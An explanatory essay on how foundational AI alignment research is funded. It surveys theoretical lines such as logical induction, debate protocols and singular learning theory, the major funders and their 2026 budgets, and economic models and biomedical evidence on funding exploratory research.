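# Funding and Institutions for Long-Term Foundational Research on AI Alignment

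## What foundational alignment research is and how research is paid for

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become very capable. Most people in the field study present models. They train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, test them for deception, or monitor their written reasoning. A smaller group does foundational alignment research, which develops the concepts, definitions and theory of alignment. Its questions include what it means for a system to have a goal, when good behaviour in training is evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and how a person could check the work of a system more able than they are. Charities, governments and AI companies pay for this research. Because it can go for years without producing anything usable, which funding arrangements and institutions suit it best is still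 an open question.

The case for foundational alignment research rests on doubt about current methods. In its grant notice for *The Alignment Project*, a research fund, the British government says today's techniques for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory set up in June 2026, see the weakness in generalisation. A company can observe how a model behaves in training and tests, which it controls, but it needs a reason to expect the same behaviour on long tasks in the world, which it does not control. The founders consider most company methods reactive, meaning that they work but give little insight into when they will stop working.

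Resolution's founders were raising money when they wrote this, but OpenAI, a leading AI company, divides the work in much the same way. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant to outside researchers, assigns work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power to the companies. It leaves much conceptual and theoretical work to people outside them, and argues that such work would matter most if today's dominant methods turned out not to scale.

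The boundary is blurred in practice, since the same person may both prove theorems and run experiments. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a catalogue of AI safety research, lists nine lines of theoretical work. One is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. In another, researchers try to prove that a safety procedure would meet its specification if it had enough data, training time and network capacity. In a third, they seek a theory of how systems learn concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's.

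### Three examples

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, the output of a long computation is fixed before anyone runs it, but someone without time to run it can only guess. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines what it would take to guess well. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A reasoner who gives a statement 50% will buy or sell its share at 50 cents. The reasoner counts as a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time and risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits against those prices.

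Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing a certain family of computations at 50 cents, while a quick rule of thumb predicts them correctly nine times in ten. A trader who used the rule would grow rich without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually learn the pattern. *Logical Induction* (2016), the original paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that meets the criterion. It also proves that the algorithm comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference, which matters because agent foundations needs to describe systems that reason about themselves. The paper defines good reasoning under limited computing time and proves that the definition can be satisfied, but the result can't be installed in a chatbot.

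Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that are stronger than their supervisors. Two systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a human judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) traces the theory to a 2018 proof that, by watching a suitably structured debate, a judge with little computing power can settle problems far too hard to solve alone. The "obfuscated arguments problem" emerged as an obstacle in 2020. A dishonest debater can, with little computation, build a long argument that contains a flaw somewhere, and the honest opponent may have no efficient way to find the flaw.

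The 2025 protocol partly gets around this. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a probability she says is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, so Bob no longer has to locate the flawed step. The method is useful only for problems that break down stably, meaning that small errors about the subclaims do not overturn the main claim, although an honest Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice even without stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the protocol's guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier work used. It offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Eight years of work have therefore produced a theorem, an obstacle, and two protocols that get around the obstacle for some problems.

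Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and the theory measures how much freedom this leaves. The settings whose loss (the error that training reduces) is within a small amount ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks like ε to the power λ as ε shrinks, where λ is called the "local learning coefficient". With one parameter w and loss w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. Adding a second parameter that affects the loss in the same way raises λ to 1, while adding one that has no effect leaves it at ½. λ is therefore half the number of parameters that the data have effectively fixed, and a change in λ during training can signal that the network's internal organisation has changed.

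The mathematician Sumio Watanabe spent over two decades on this theory. As *You Are What You Eat* (2025) explains, most of its results concern Bayesian inference, which tracks a probability distribution over possible parameter values, whereas engineers train networks by repeatedly adjusting a single set of values to reduce error. Experiments have nonetheless found the theory a useful guide to real networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of approaches to such a theory, treats Watanabe's theory as one serious route among several. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) applied it to much larger models, but cautioned that a change in λ does not by itself reveal which computation has changed.

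### Why this work is hard to fund

Foundational alignment research is slow to produce results. Watanabe had been developing his theory for years before anyone applied it to alignment, and researchers in debate theory are still working to remove the limits of their protocols. Resolution's founders think that none of the nonprofits in alignment theory has yet affected how companies build frontier models. After two years, a funder will often find it hard to tell whether the work is going well.

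Few people can judge foundational alignment research. When a line of research has only a handful of specialists, most competent referees are the applicant's collaborators or rivals. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes how early funders had to decide whom to support without the usual signs of credibility, because the field had no university programmes, credentials or record of success. Professional grantmakers only partly solve this problem. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) writes from experience on the governance side of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, that the job favours breadth over depth and that grantmakers must often defer to others.

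Foundational research often produces a definition or a negative result. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, but no benchmark measures how good a definition is. Describing the obfuscated arguments problem was valuable because it warned people off a method that would have failed, although it did not immediately make any model safer. Campos and Schiff contrast the field of extreme AI risk with environmental work, where a donor can look at water quality or carbon dioxide emissions. The contrast is sharper for theory than for empirical work such as a new monitoring technique, which researchers can at least try on a model right away.

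No customer pays for foundational alignment research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies have weaker commercial reasons to fund foundational, pre-product safety science than to fund better products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off. It calls such science a global public good, meaning that everyone gains from it, including competitors who contributed nothing. Companies do have a reason to pay for alignment work that makes their current products behave well.

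Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding in AI safety are biased against ambitious research, and thanked people who had taken on ambitious problems without success. Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for containing untrustworthy AI, was less sure. He replied that he was glad of the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but that the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. A funder therefore can't correct the bias just by favouring research that looks ambitious.

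Other sciences share some of these problems. Drug development is slow, but it has buyers and a clear test of success. Pure mathematics has hardly any customers and few people who can judge it, but universities employ mathematicians to teach, and those who can judge a proof can tell whether it is correct. In alignment, a theorem may be correctly proved and still have no bearing on the systems that companies build.

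### Ways of paying for research

The forms of payment differ in what the funder buys and in who bears the loss when the research fails. That loss includes both the funder's money and the researcher's years of work.

| Form | What the payer buys | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | A described piece of work with stated aims and an end date | The funder loses the money; the researcher may have nothing to show in the next application |
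| People-based award | The time of a chosen researcher, who decides what to work on | Mostly the funder, who bets on a person without knowing where the work will lead |
| General support | The running of an organisation, with no restriction to a project | The funder, though staff depend on renewal |
| Salaried post in a laboratory | Continuing work under an employer's direction | The employer, for as long as it keeps the post; the researcher if priorities change |
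| Contract | A specified product or service | The contractor if the price is fixed; the payer if the contract covers costs |
| Prize | A result that someone has already achieved | The researcher, who works unpaid and may win nothing |

Alignment funders have used most of these. The Alignment Project awards project grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions scholarships and career-transition grants to individuals, some of whom went on to found research organisations. In November 2022 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million over two years as general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists another grant, of $75,000, for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how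 to design an AI system that lets people switch it off.

Prizes and contracts both require someone to state in advance what would count as success, which is hard to do when the problem itself has yet to be defined. Grants are more flexible. Hazell describes asking applicants to lengthen or shorten the grant period, or making the second half of the money conditional on milestones. Terms vary, so researchers with grants can have different amounts of freedom.

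### The size of the field in 2026

The broadest recent figures are in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic funding up to mid-2026 totals under $5 billion. The actual total is probably well below that, because if Coefficient's share has stayed above half, the published figures add up to something more like $2 or $3 billion. Climate philanthropy came to between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023 alone, which Coefficient estimates is about 20 times the AI safety figure for 2024.

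Very few people decide where the money goes. Hazell estimated, in 20 minutes and with low confidence, that there were 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worldwide in March 2026, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. At $1 billion a year, 30 to 60 people would each direct about $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours reports that funders routinely say their giving is limited more by staff capacity than by money. This puts theoretical research at a disadvantage, because conceptual proposals take longer to understand than most.

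The main funders are these:

- Coefficient Giving, the largest by a wide margin, draws most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year round from individuals and small groups.
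- Longview Philanthropy runs its own AI programme and advises large donors.
- Schmidt Sciences supports basic technical research by academics and nonprofits.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs The Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public, charitable and company sources.

Critics and insiders agree that the money is concentrated. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, counted more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk from AI by a small circle of donors (Fortune, 2025). Coefficient has asked for other funders to correct its blind spots. More money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes, not just AI safety, and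 depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several existing donors are heavily exposed to AI valuations too.

No published budget shows how much of this funding reaches theory, but staff numbers give a rough idea. The Shallow Review's 2025 estimates for eight of its nine lines of theoretical work add up to between 14 and 73 full-time people; it has no figure for the ninth, agent foundations. Some names appear under several headings, which suggests double counting, but the total also leaves out debate and singular learning theory, which the review lists elsewhere. By comparison, the review estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks, a single line of empirical work. If each of 73 theorists cost $300,000 a year, a generous assumption, the total would be about $22 million, or a twentieth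 of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. That proportion has since begun to shift, chiefly because of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026, which Berger, as quoted by Pirate Wires (2026), called Coefficient's biggest yet for technical AI safety.

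## What economic theory says about paying for exploration

Around 1960 economists worked out why businesses tend to leave basic research to others, and later economists asked how to pay someone to try an approach that will probably fail. Their models were not designed with alignment in mind, but they show when patient funding works better than ordinary payment by results.

### Why firms underinvest in basic research

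Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, published an early version of the argument in 1959. Basic research often proves useful in fields nobody had in mind when it began, and a firm that pays for it can profit only from the results relevant to its own business. According to *Apresentação* (Albuquerque, 2008), an introduction to a reprint of the paper, Nelson concluded that private firms left to themselves would do too little basic research, and that universities are the best place for it because academics have reasons to publish quickly.

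Firms with many lines of business are a partial exception. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) cites Nelson's example of Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new field without a product in mind because it expected to find a use for almost any breakthrough in chemistry. His work led to nylon. By the same logic, a large AI company has more reason to pay for alignment theory than a small one, since it could apply a result to every model it sells.

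Kenneth Arrow, also at RAND, gave a fuller account in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treats research as the production of information and finds three reasons why a market will produce too little of it. First, research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure. Second, its results are hard to own, because using an idea tends to reveal it. Third, information costs no more to produce for a thousand users than for one, so society does best if everyone can have it free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. These problems are worst for basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research.

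Akcigit and colleagues tried to measure the problem with data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. They estimate that firms doing basic research don't take into account 68% of the benefit it spreads across industries. In their model, firms do too much applied research, so a uniform research subsidy worsens that excess and achieves little. The best policy would cover 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research, and it would still be worthwhile if firms mislabelled up to about half of their work. These figures depend on patents and product lines, which alignment theory hardly has, but the reasoning about subsidies may still apply to alignment. A donor who funds "AI safety" without distinguishing theory from work close to products could pay mostly for things that companies would have done anyway.

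Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that are not run for profit should finance research. He saw that they would then have to decide how much to spend and on whom. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist C. J. Hitch gave an example of such choices going badly. Before the Second World War, companies competing to supply the American army with aircraft built prototypes at their own expense, and the army flew them. After the war, the Air Force chose from drawings and tended to favour the company that made the most optimistic promises. A funder reading research proposals is in much the same position as the post-war Air Force.

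In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his early work but thought that market failure explained too little. The fact that firms do basic research badly does not show which institution would do it well. Answering that question requires looking at what researchers will do under different terms.

### Trying an unknown method

Arrow had noticed that protecting researchers from the consequences of failure makes them more willing to take risks but weakens their reason to try hard. Manso (2011) modeled this problem in *Motivating Innovation*. In each of two periods, a worker can shirk, use a known method or try an unknown one, and then either succeeds or fails. The employer sees the results but not what the worker did, and can't pay a negative wage.

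Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The unknown method has a 30% chance of being excellent, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and a 70% chance of being poor, in which case it succeeds 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so anyone with a single year should use the known method.

With a second year, the researcher can use what they learned in the first. One success raises the unknown method's expected success rate from 41% to 66%, because success is much more likely if the method is excellent. One failure lowers the rate to about 24%. A researcher who tries the unknown method first should therefore keep it after a success and go back to the known method after a failure. Over two years, this plan yields 0.41 + 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.5, or 0.976 expected successes, slightly fewer than the 1.0 from using the known method twice.

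Let p be the known method's success rate, q the unknown method's initial expected rate, and s its expected rate after one success. In general, exploring is worthwhile over two periods if q is at least p/(1 + s − p). In the example, q is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.43.

With a third year, trying the unknown method first becomes the better choice. If it fails in the first year, the researcher returns to the known method for the remaining two. If it succeeds, they try it again. A second success raises its expected success rate to 83%, so they continue, while a failure in the second year leads them to return to the known method. This plan yields about 1.565 expected successes, against 1.5 from using only the known method. Over ten years, even the crude rule of dropping the unknown method at its first failure yields about 5.5 expected successes against 5, because the researcher can keep using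 a good method once they find it.

Sharing has a similar effect. Manso points out that a team should explore more than a person working alone, since everyone gains from one member's discovery. In the example, suppose two researchers work for two years. One tries the unknown method in the first year, and both adopt it if it succeeds. Together they expect 2.04 successes, against 2.0 if both stay with the known method. One person exploring alone over the same two years would expect fewer successes than with the known method. A field whose members publish can therefore benefit from more exploration than any one of them would choose alone, which is Arrow's argument on a small scale.

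### Why early reviews and bonuses can backfire

A funder who thinks three years ahead would want the researcher in this example to explore. But suppose the funder pays for the second and third years only if the first year succeeds, and the researcher wants as many successes as possible. The known method then yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0 expected successes, while exploring yields about 0.975. The researcher picks the known method because of the early review.

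More reviews do not always make things worse. If the funder also ends funding after a failure in the second year, exploring gives 0.905 expected successes and the known method gives 0.875, since a new method that passes one review will probably pass the next. But a researcher who mainly wants to keep their funding would still choose the known method, because it gives 1.75 expected funded years and exploring gives 1.68.

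Bonuses raise the same difficulty because the funder can't see which method the researcher used. A bonus encourages exploration only if explorers are more likely than other researchers to earn it.

| Result that earns the bonus | Chance with the known method | Chance when exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first year | 50% | 41% |
| Failure in the first year | 50% | 59% |
| Success in both years | 25% | 27.1% |

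Paying for a first-year success encourages the researcher to use the known method. Paying for success in both years, or even for an early failure, encourages exploration. Manso proves that the cheapest contract for exploration pays nothing for an early success alone and pays well for two successes. If the researcher fails at first, it pays just enough for a later success to keep them working.

The contract may also reward the early failure itself. It does so when the known method is tempting and exploration is what Manso calls "radical", meaning that an early failure is stronger evidence of exploring than two successes are. Exploration is radical in the example, where an explorer is 1.18 times as likely as a user of the known method to fail at first, but only 1.08 times as likely to succeed twice. Someone who does nothing fails even more often, so the contract must also reward late success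 enough that idling isn't worth it. It always pays more for an early failure followed by a success than for an early success followed by a failure.

All this depends on the funder keeping its word. A series of one-year contracts can reproduce the best contract for routine work, but not the best one for exploration. If the unknown method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will persuade anyone to try it. Manso sees academic tenure as one way to make the long promise believable. He still leaves room for funders to stop a project, because the threat of dismissal discourages idleness as well as exploration, and which effect matters more depends on the researcher. Even when funders tolerate failure, explorers need prompt and honest feedback to know when to give up.

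Funders can announce that they tolerate failure more easily than they can convince researchers of it. Bank of America once turned 25 branches into test sites for new services and told the team running them that 30% of its experiments should fail. In the first year, only 10% did. According to Manso, the team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank and that too many failures would get in the way. An alignment researcher whose funder officially tolerates failure may likewise worry that too many failures would hurt their chances of getting the next grant.

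In Manso's own summary of the evidence, a laboratory experiment and a comparison of life-science funding policies both support tolerance for early failure. He also cites a study by Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf in which companies that gave their heads of research more long-term incentives had more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives showed no such link. This is a correlation, which could arise because companies with better research pay differently.

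If a funder of alignment theory makes the second half of a grant depend on a positive result after a year, the grant resembles the contract that drives researchers to the known method. It would do less harm to base that payment on whether the researcher tried the hard thing and learned enough to decide what to do next. In Manso's model, if the funder can partly observe what the researcher does, the best contract pays partly for that. Judging the researcher's efforts this way requires a reviewer who understands the work.

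### Work that is hard to measure

Manso's argument is about which results to reward. He also summarises two older arguments, one by Bengt Holmström and one by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, about results that nobody can measure well. In 1989 Holmström argued that measures of innovative work are noisy, so pay should depend on them less. A researcher may do everything right and have nothing to show for it, so tying their income closely to results would mostly pay them for luck.

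Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analyzed how to pay people who have several tasks. Raising the reward for one task draws attention away from the others, so paying for performance may be a mistake even where performance on one task is easy to measure. For example, a theorist might divide the week between writing papers, which are easy to count, and looking for a better definition of deception in AI systems. If the theorist's next grant depends on the number of papers, each day spent on the definition lowers their chance of funding, and they will spend fewer days on it. A funder who wants both may do better to pay a flat salary and accept fewer papers.

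The problem would be serious for a funder who supports theory and experiments from one budget. Experiments produce benchmark scores and demonstrations, and theory rarely does, so a common scoring system would draw researchers towards experiments even if every reviewer valued theory. Separate budgets would help, as would judging theorists only against other theorists. But weak incentives, such as a flat salary, give an unproductive researcher little reason to change.

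### When freedom should give way to direction

A funder can also hire researchers into an organisation and tell them what to work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, ask when this is better than letting researchers choose. In the paper's model, a product is worth something only if every stage of a long line of research succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can work on that stage or follow some other question. University scientists make this choice themselves, while a firm makes it for its scientists and has to pay them more because they dislike giving it up.

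Directing scientists therefore improves the chance of reaching the next stage, because everyone stays on the task, but it requires a higher wage. The benefit and the cost are both proportional to how often the scientists would have preferred to work on something else, so that frequency cancels out. Direction is better when p × V is greater than z, where p is the chance that directed work completes the stage, V is the value of completing it, and z is the extra pay a scientist would need to do the less appealing work.

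The value of success at a stage, V, grows as the product gets closer, so it is never best to direct scientists in the early stages and leave them free in the later ones. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten stages. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter next to the prize, and everyone should be working on the drug. At the first stage, the other nine may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, so success there is worth only about $10 million, and it matters whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year.

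They also give an eight-stage example in which the final product is worth 100. The best arrangement leaves the first three stages to academics and the last five to a firm, which gives a 7.8% chance of finishing and an expected profit of 2.08. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4% and the profit to 0.06, because the firm pays higher wages and so hires too few people for the early stages. The example exaggerates the advantage of freedom by assuming that academics cost nothing. Real differences in pay are smaller. In a study they cite, biologists with several job offers accepted roughly 20–30% less for posts with more scientific freedom.

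The case for freedom is even stronger if scientists who follow their own interests sometimes start valuable new lines of research. A firm ignores such lines when they are too far from a product to cover its wages, so the handover to firms should come later. Aghion and colleagues also find that bonuses for academics should be small. If everyone must do the practical work, hiring people who have agreed to take direction is cheaper than paying bonuses to people who have been promised a choice.

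Alignment theory has no numbered stages, but some of its problems are much better defined than others. A director could reasonably have assigned people to the obfuscated arguments problem once debate researchers had described it, but nobody could sensibly assign the next step in working out what it means for a system to have a goal. On this reading, a funder should direct work once competent people agree on what the next result would look like, and until then should choose researchers and let them decide what to work on.

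The director also has to know which work is practical. In one version of the model by Aghion and colleagues, managers must spend effort to find this out, and those who don't lack the knowledge to direct anyone. In alignment, even the experts disagree about which theory will matter, so an organisation that directs its theorists early may get all the drawbacks of direction and little of the benefit.

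### Where alignment theory strains the assumptions

Manso's contract works only if someone can recognise late success. In his model everybody eventually sees whether the second period succeeded, but in alignment it may take years to find out whether a correct theorem bears on real systems. In the worked example, if the funder always judges the first year correctly but is wrong about the second year 16% of the time, equally often in either direction, explorers and users of the known method are equally likely to collect the bonus for two successes, at 25% each. The bonus then no longer encourages exploration. If the unknown method were more promising, the bonus could still encourage exploration at a somewhat higher error rate. But where nobody can judge late success at all, the funder loses the contract's main instrument and can only pay researchers a salary and trust them to explore.

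Manso recognises a version of this problem in companies, which may have no verifiable measure of an employee's long-term performance. He proposes a culture that tolerates failure, enforced by the employer's reputation. That could work for an alignment funder with a long record of renewing good researchers' grants after failed projects, but a new funder has no such record.

The model also assumes that the researcher will have time to use what they learn. In the three-year example, exploring loses 0.09 expected successes in the first year and gains about 0.155 over the next two. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of having those two years is above roughly 58%. This weakens the case for slow research for anyone who believes that very capable AI is close.

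The success rate of the known method matters at least as much. Supporters of foundational work fear that today's training methods will fail on more capable models. If so, the methods' record overstates their value for aligning those models. In the example, lowering the known method's success rate from 50% to 45% makes exploring better even over two years, with 0.947 expected successes against 0.9. Nobody has measured the known method's actual success rate, and much of the argument between supporters of theory and supporters of work on present models depends on it.

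It may not be possible to put numbers on an unknown method at all. Nelson came to think that his early paper and Arrow's were wrong to treat research as a gamble with known odds. Often nobody had even imagined the path that events later took, let alone given it a probability. In that situation, Arrow's advice to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in seems more useful than any exact contract. This is a reason not to put most of the budget for alignment theory into one agenda, or into one institute unless it pursues several approaches.

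Finally, Manso assumes that the employer has already hired the worker. He leaves open how to design a contract that attracts creative people but not conventional ones or shirkers. Long, forgiving grants appeal to all three groups. A funder who can't rely on late results to tell them apart has to do more of the screening before awarding grants, by looking closely at applicants' past work and how they think.

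## Comparisons of people-based and project-based funding

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested Manso's theory by comparing two groups of successful American biologists. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research charity that chooses people and gives them freedom. The other relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, which mostly pays for projects described in advance. Advocates of funding "people, not projects" still rely heavily on this study.

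### The Howard Hughes study

The standard NIH grant, the R01, is a project grant. In the 1990s it lasted three to five years, according to MIT News, and funding stopped immediately if the NIH declined to renew it. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years at a time, urged them to take risks, and gave anyone it dropped two more years of support. HHMI's first review was lenient, and investigators felt that reviewers mainly wanted them to start new and uncertain projects. Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that results counted for much more in the second review. HHMI's terms are close to the contract Manso recommends for exploration.

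The two schemes overlap in practice. The science blog Nintil points out that R01 applicants have often done part of the proposed work already, and that they spend some of the money on other things. HHMI investigators still apply for R01s because HHMI does not pay for everyone in their laboratories. Nintil guesses that NIH funding is roughly 80% project-based and 20% people-based, and that HHMI funding is roughly 30% project-based and 70% people-based.

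The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. The main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Since the HHMI scientists already had stronger records, Azoulay and colleagues adjusted the comparison in two ways.

First, they used each scientist's record to estimate how likely HHMI would have been to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI appointees. The record included important papers written as head of a laboratory, total R01 funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory. Second, they compared changes in output instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If the HHMI group's output rises by six papers and the prize winners' by two, the estimated effect of HHMI funding is four papers.

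In the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also increased the number of "flops" by 35%. A flop is a paper that attracts fewer citations, adjusted for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues emphasize the flops because talent alone would explain more successes but not more failures.

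The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, flops made up about the same share of a scientist's papers as before. The share of papers in the top 1%, however, rose by about two-fifths.

HHMI investigators also changed subject more than the prize winners did. The keywords in their own work were about 10% more varied, and a wider range of journals cited them. The evidence that their topics were newer is weak. Nintil notes that the simplest estimate of the age of their keywords shows no statistically significant effect, and the others show a difference of about 0.027 years, or ten days.

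The largest gap was in training. The average HHMI investigator trained 1.13 scientists who later won early-career prizes themselves, compared with 0.24 for the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that young researchers with a taste for exploration may have sought out HHMI laboratories, in which case the laboratories attracted some of this talent rather than creating it.

### How much of the effect is selection

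HHMI looks for people who have already had a big success without their mentor's name on the paper. Nintil sets out the average HHMI investigator's record as a multiple of the average prize winner's, without any adjustment:

| Measure | Before appointment | Whole career |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |
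| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Most of the gap existed before HHMI funding began. It widened afterwards by more than the table suggests, because the career totals include the earlier papers. The funding could have caused the widening, or HHMI could have picked researchers who would have pulled ahead anyway.

The weighting can correct only for factors recorded in the data. HHMI interviews its candidates, and its judges can read their papers and ask colleagues about them. The statistical model of HHMI's choices explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and Nintil doubts that the rest is chance.

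Suppose two scientists have each written four top papers in five years, but one normally writes four and the other normally writes two and a half and has been lucky. If HHMI's judges can tell them apart and fund the first scientist, but the data show no difference between them, the first will write 60% more top papers over the next five years even if the award has no effect. Nintil compares this to picking fund managers on past returns, and notes that the comparison group's output of top papers did fall after matching, which Azoulay and colleagues leave unexplained.

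Azoulay and colleagues partly answer this objection. The two groups had been similar beforehand in how novel their topics were and in the range of journals that cited them. Similar people also sit on the panels that award early-career prizes, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be much better at spotting scientists inclined to explore. Those scientists also couldn't simply apply, because universities nominated the candidates at that time. Nintil replies that universities would have learned what HHMI liked. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that the judges recognised scientists who were about to do something important.

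Two other results suggest a smaller effect than 96%. A simpler difference-in-differences estimate, which the study describes as less vulnerable to existing trends, gives 43%. The working-paper version also compared the HHMI investigators with 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT award, which goes to especially promising projects. Before any adjustment, the HHMI group had written three times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, but only 50% more than the MERIT holders, and about as many top-5% papers as the MERIT holders. The 43% is the more cautious estimate of the HHMI award's effect, and even that may include some unobserved selection.

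HHMI also funds its investigators generously, recently at around $1 million a year per investigator, according to Nintil. Some of this replaces other money, since HHMI investigators went from receiving more NIH funding than the prize winners to receiving less. But a scientist with spare money and a better-equipped laboratory might write more top papers whatever the length and terms of the grant.

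Azoulay told MIT News that the study does not imply the NIH should turn itself into HHMI. Much of the value of science comes from refining earlier breakthroughs, and short, narrow grants may work well for that. He considered the right mix of exploration and exploitation an open question. He also doubted whether HHMI's model would scale. HHMI had only about 250 investigators when Nintil wrote, and all of them had already succeeded in a system that runs on project grants. Nintil thinks more scientists would benefit from HHMI's terms, though the study can't show how many.

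### The Pioneer Award

The NIH had begun its own experiment in 2004. Biologists had complained that R01 applications, which call for detailed plans and preliminary data, discouraged risk. According to the NIH, many also thought that past innovation was a good predictor of future innovation. The resulting Director's Pioneer Award pays about $700,000 a year for five years, and applicants submit a CV and a short research outline instead of a full project plan.

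Nintil describes in detail an evaluation of 35 Pioneers from the first three years. It used more comparison groups than the HHMI study, including R01 holders with similar records, randomly chosen R01 holders, HHMI investigators, and finalists who had just missed the award. The evaluators counted citations and had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

On all the measures combined, Nintil ranks the Pioneers and HHMI investigators about equal, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random R01 holders. Experts rated a paper at the lower quartile of the Pioneers' papers about as highly as one at the upper quartile of the matched R01 holders' papers.

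The Pioneer Award looked worse than R01s per dollar. An average R01 costs almost half as much as a Pioneer Award, and the same money spent on random R01s would have produced about twice as many papers. Most of these random portfolios would also have collected more citations in total. A funder who cares only about rare major advances should give little weight to total citations, and the Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those of the random portfolios. However, this comparison of top papers does not adjust for cost.

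The finalists come closest to a fair control group, but they had slightly weaker citation records than the winners, and their ideas may also have differed. Although the scheme was for funding people, reviewers also judged their projects, and turned down some excellent scientists whose proposals resembled their existing work or would easily find money elsewhere. The reviewers were often right that applicants could find other money, as 80% of unsuccessful applicants went on to do at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24% did all of it.

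Of 21 Pioneers interviewed in an earlier round, seven had used their freedom to change what they were working on, and six thought their project had failed. Nintil takes the failures as a healthy sign, since a scheme meant to fund risky research is probably not funding much of it if nobody fails.

### Stability without extra money

Unlike HHMI and the Pioneer Award, which gave a few people a lot of money, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) gives many people stable funding, often in smaller amounts. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), an NIH institute that supports basic biology, launched it in 2015. One grant supports all of a laboratory's work that falls within the institute's mission. NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* describes the program's aims as giving researchers more stability and flexibility and distributing funds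 more widely.

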